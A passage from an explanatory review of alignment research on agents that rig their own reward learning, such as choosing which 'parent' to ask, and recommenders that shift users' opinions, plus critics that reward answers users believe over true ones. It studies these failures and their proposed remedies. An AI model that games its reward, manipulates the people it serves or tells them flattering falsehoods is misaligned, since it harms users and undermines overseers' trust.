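The same discussions include a counterargument. Suppose an agent in a boat race is rewarded only for winning and learns to make a pointless circle before it finishes. It may keep circling because it wins when it does, but training would favour shorter circles and never more elaborate ones. Training a very capable agent would also require varied tasks and a lot of curiosity, which should expose most outdated values. Others reply that a capable agent has to explore selectively, because most random behaviour leads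 nowhere, and that it will use its current values to choose what to explore. The grid-world experiments on policy confounding tested a related failure, but the chess case and the extension to very capable agents are thought experiments.

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can also have a reason to interfere with its evidence. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning process.

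Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. A history $h$ is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process assigns to each complete history a probability $P(R \mid h)$ that $R$ is the right reward function. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

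$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The policy affects which histories occur, and the history affects both the agent's score and which reward function is used to calculate it. The agent can therefore raise $V$ by steering towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is then worth 10, and asking the father is worth 1.

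Now suppose that the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But the child scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the choice is worse under every reward function the child might learn.

They define two properties that a good learning process should have. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change:

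$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment. The history can change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, but not which reward function belongs to that environment. For example, if the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.

The weaker property, called unriggable, requires only that the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible histories, is the same for every policy. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still determines the career.

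An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

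Such cases also generally break down if the agent gains extra information, as the 2021 forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains. If the child overhears that the mother favours banking, asking her guarantees that answer, while asking the father leaves the chance of banking at 50%.

### Agents that avoid the answer

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid world, using Q-learning with 1,000 runs per setting. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. The agent loses 0.1 reward each turn. If the agent asks neither parent, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half.

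A second agent, called counterfactual, learns what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The researchers treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
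| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and back even though her answer is certain, because the answer doesn't count until it is in the history. In the second, it never asks, because an answer of "doctor" would leave it with a reward of at most 1. It takes the money instead and remains formally uncertain. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

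These results confirm that agents find the manipulative policies through ordinary learning when the rules reward them. The researchers wrote those rules themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real reward learning has the same flaw.

In principle, the counterfactual remedy works for any learning process. For example, an agent might have to maximise whatever reward its owners would have written on a piece of paper if they had never switched it on. It could still write its own note, but that note would give no information about what the owners would have written. In practice, somebody has to define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely and work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

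*Reward function learning*, an earlier 2018 forum post, extends this warning to human feedback in general and suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. It also points out that an uninfluenceable process isn't necessarily good. For example, an agent that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that learns what its owner wants and does the opposite.

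A commenter on the post proposed separating the part of the system that learns values from the part that acts. The learning part would ask the most informative questions without predicting how they might change the person's answers. The post's author replied that asking people about their preferences teaches the system what they want, but may also lead them to discover something about themselves or form new preferences. People's preferences are often incomplete, so forming new ones is necessary, but it also gives a system the opportunity to manipulate people.

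### A graphical test for incentives to change opinions

Causal influence diagrams can show when an agent might benefit from changing a person. The value of information concerns what an agent would gain by knowing a variable. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for variables that the agent would gain by influencing. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some choice $d$ and given what the agent observes, every optimal policy satisfies

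$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Suppose $X$ responds to a decision $d$ while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its success. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

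They apply this test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, and this path from posts to clicks allows an incentive to change the opinions. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but they are not on such a path because the posts come too late to change them.

Suppose a calm user clicks on 10% of calm posts and 8% of angry ones, but one angry post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 20% of angry posts. Ten calm posts earn 1.0 click on average. Ten angry posts earn 0.08 + 9 × 0.20, or 1.88 clicks, so the system has an incentive to make the user angry.

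Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Ten angry posts would then earn only 0.8, because the model always predicts the clicks of a calm user. Changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the reward. The model must not learn from people whose opinions earlier posts have changed, so one could train it on posts offered individually.

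The theorem shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects, since a post that the original user would like could still change their mind. Everitt and colleagues didn't test the redesign on a working recommender.

### Whose preferences should count?

The redesign also assumes that the original opinions are the right ones to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

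In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

If Bob always judges each action by the values he holds at the time, ten exposures earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The best policy is therefore to convert him whenever the task lasts more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

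If the system judges every outcome by the values Bob starts with, it leaves him alone when he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he never recovers. The same can happen with a therapy chatbot if its reward model learned from a patient when he still approved of his unhealthy thoughts. Scoring posts by what a user would have clicked on at the start carries a similar risk.

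Giving the agent $\theta$ as an input would let it predict Bob's reactions more accurately, but it would still need a rule for which version of Bob to satisfy. The mathematics can't determine that rule, because Carroll and colleagues describe other scenarios with exactly the same numbers in which the influence seems desirable.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. These are theoretical results and toy examples, but they show that a better reward model alone can't settle which objective the agent should have.

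*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. This avoids choosing a single correct set of preferences, but somebody still has to choose the baseline and the limits.

### Systems that make their users easier to predict

A learning system may change people even if nobody intends it to plan ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by improving its model or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

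The shift is sometimes desirable. For example, a collision alarm that works well makes the crashes it predicts less common. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with incentives that a learner normally ignores but can start to follow when the training method changes.

They built a simple test from the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
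|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and always defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

Basic policy gradient agents passed by defecting. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that cooperate tend to be better off when the agents are compared, so the method copies them, even though each agent's own learning rule gives no weight to the future.

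Without any such selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its previous action, so its defections mostly followed defections and earned −0.5, while its cooperation mostly followed cooperation and earned 0. A discount factor of zero removed future rewards from the objective, but the rewards in the data still depended on earlier actions.

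The researchers then simulated a news service. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60% and smaller shifts when it was below.

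The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment, so an agent that cooperates benefits whichever agent comes next instead of itself. This reduced cooperation to near the normal level in most versions of the simple test, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such changes, but it doesn't show how easily real people change.

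Evidence on whether bots can influence people is mixed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, though the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use. The researchers had given the chatbots those objectives, so the study shows that chatbots can influence people but not that they learn this goal. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave Reddit users symbolic awards that appeared to come from humans or bots. The awards didn't make users more active, and bot awards that users had supposedly won in a lottery could make them less active. The researchers caution that people may be less resistant to systems that simulate conversation.

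### What would an advanced agent's value function depend on?

If a system can affect the people who judge it, it matters whether its value function depends on the quality of its work or on what those people will believe about it. One argument in online discussions is that an agent's value function will inevitably differ from its reward function because the two can take different inputs. The reward may come from outside as a single number, while the value function takes the agent's internal model of the world as input and can therefore assign a value to an abstract idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". On this view, the agent may pursue something other than its reward.

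Critics reply that the value function and the reward function are supposed to differ. If an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The value function only has to predict the total future reward correctly, given the reward function and the world model. The person who made the original argument accepted this and restated the concern as a possible gap between the value function and the expected sum of rewards. One critic suggests requiring that the predictions almost never be catastrophically wrong, which is stricter than requiring them to be accurate on average.

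But a value function can meet that standard and still depend on the wrong things if the reward comes from fallible judges. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026) considers a chatbot with a separate critic that learns to predict human ratings from a world model's internal states. At first the critic might only check whether the world model predicts that the user will say "great". Later it might compare the chatbot's answer with what the world model represents as true, which would favour honesty.

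To predict the user's replies, the model also has to represent the user's beliefs. The critic can therefore compare the answer with those beliefs instead of with the truth. The introduction argues that this comparison is about as simple and predicts ratings better, because users reward false answers they believe and sometimes punish true ones they don't. Suppose users misjudge 10 out of 100 answers. A critic that tracks the truth gets those 10 ratings wrong, while one that tracks the users' beliefs can get all 100 right.

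This argument is about a simplified design and isn't based on an experiment. The introduction notes that current language models don't have a separate critic trained from scratch, and that they start from human text, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. It is also unclear how far human concepts would constrain such a critic. One commenter argues that the world provides rich structure for the model to learn, while the reward is only a single number and so gives the critic much less guidance towards concepts like honesty. Another replies that many such numbers, given by a capable judge across varied situations, can convey a lot of information during training.

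One remedy in the introduction is to prevent the AI from modelling the people who give the rewards. This would remove the misleading input, but it would be hard to do with a chatbot that has to predict what its users will say next.
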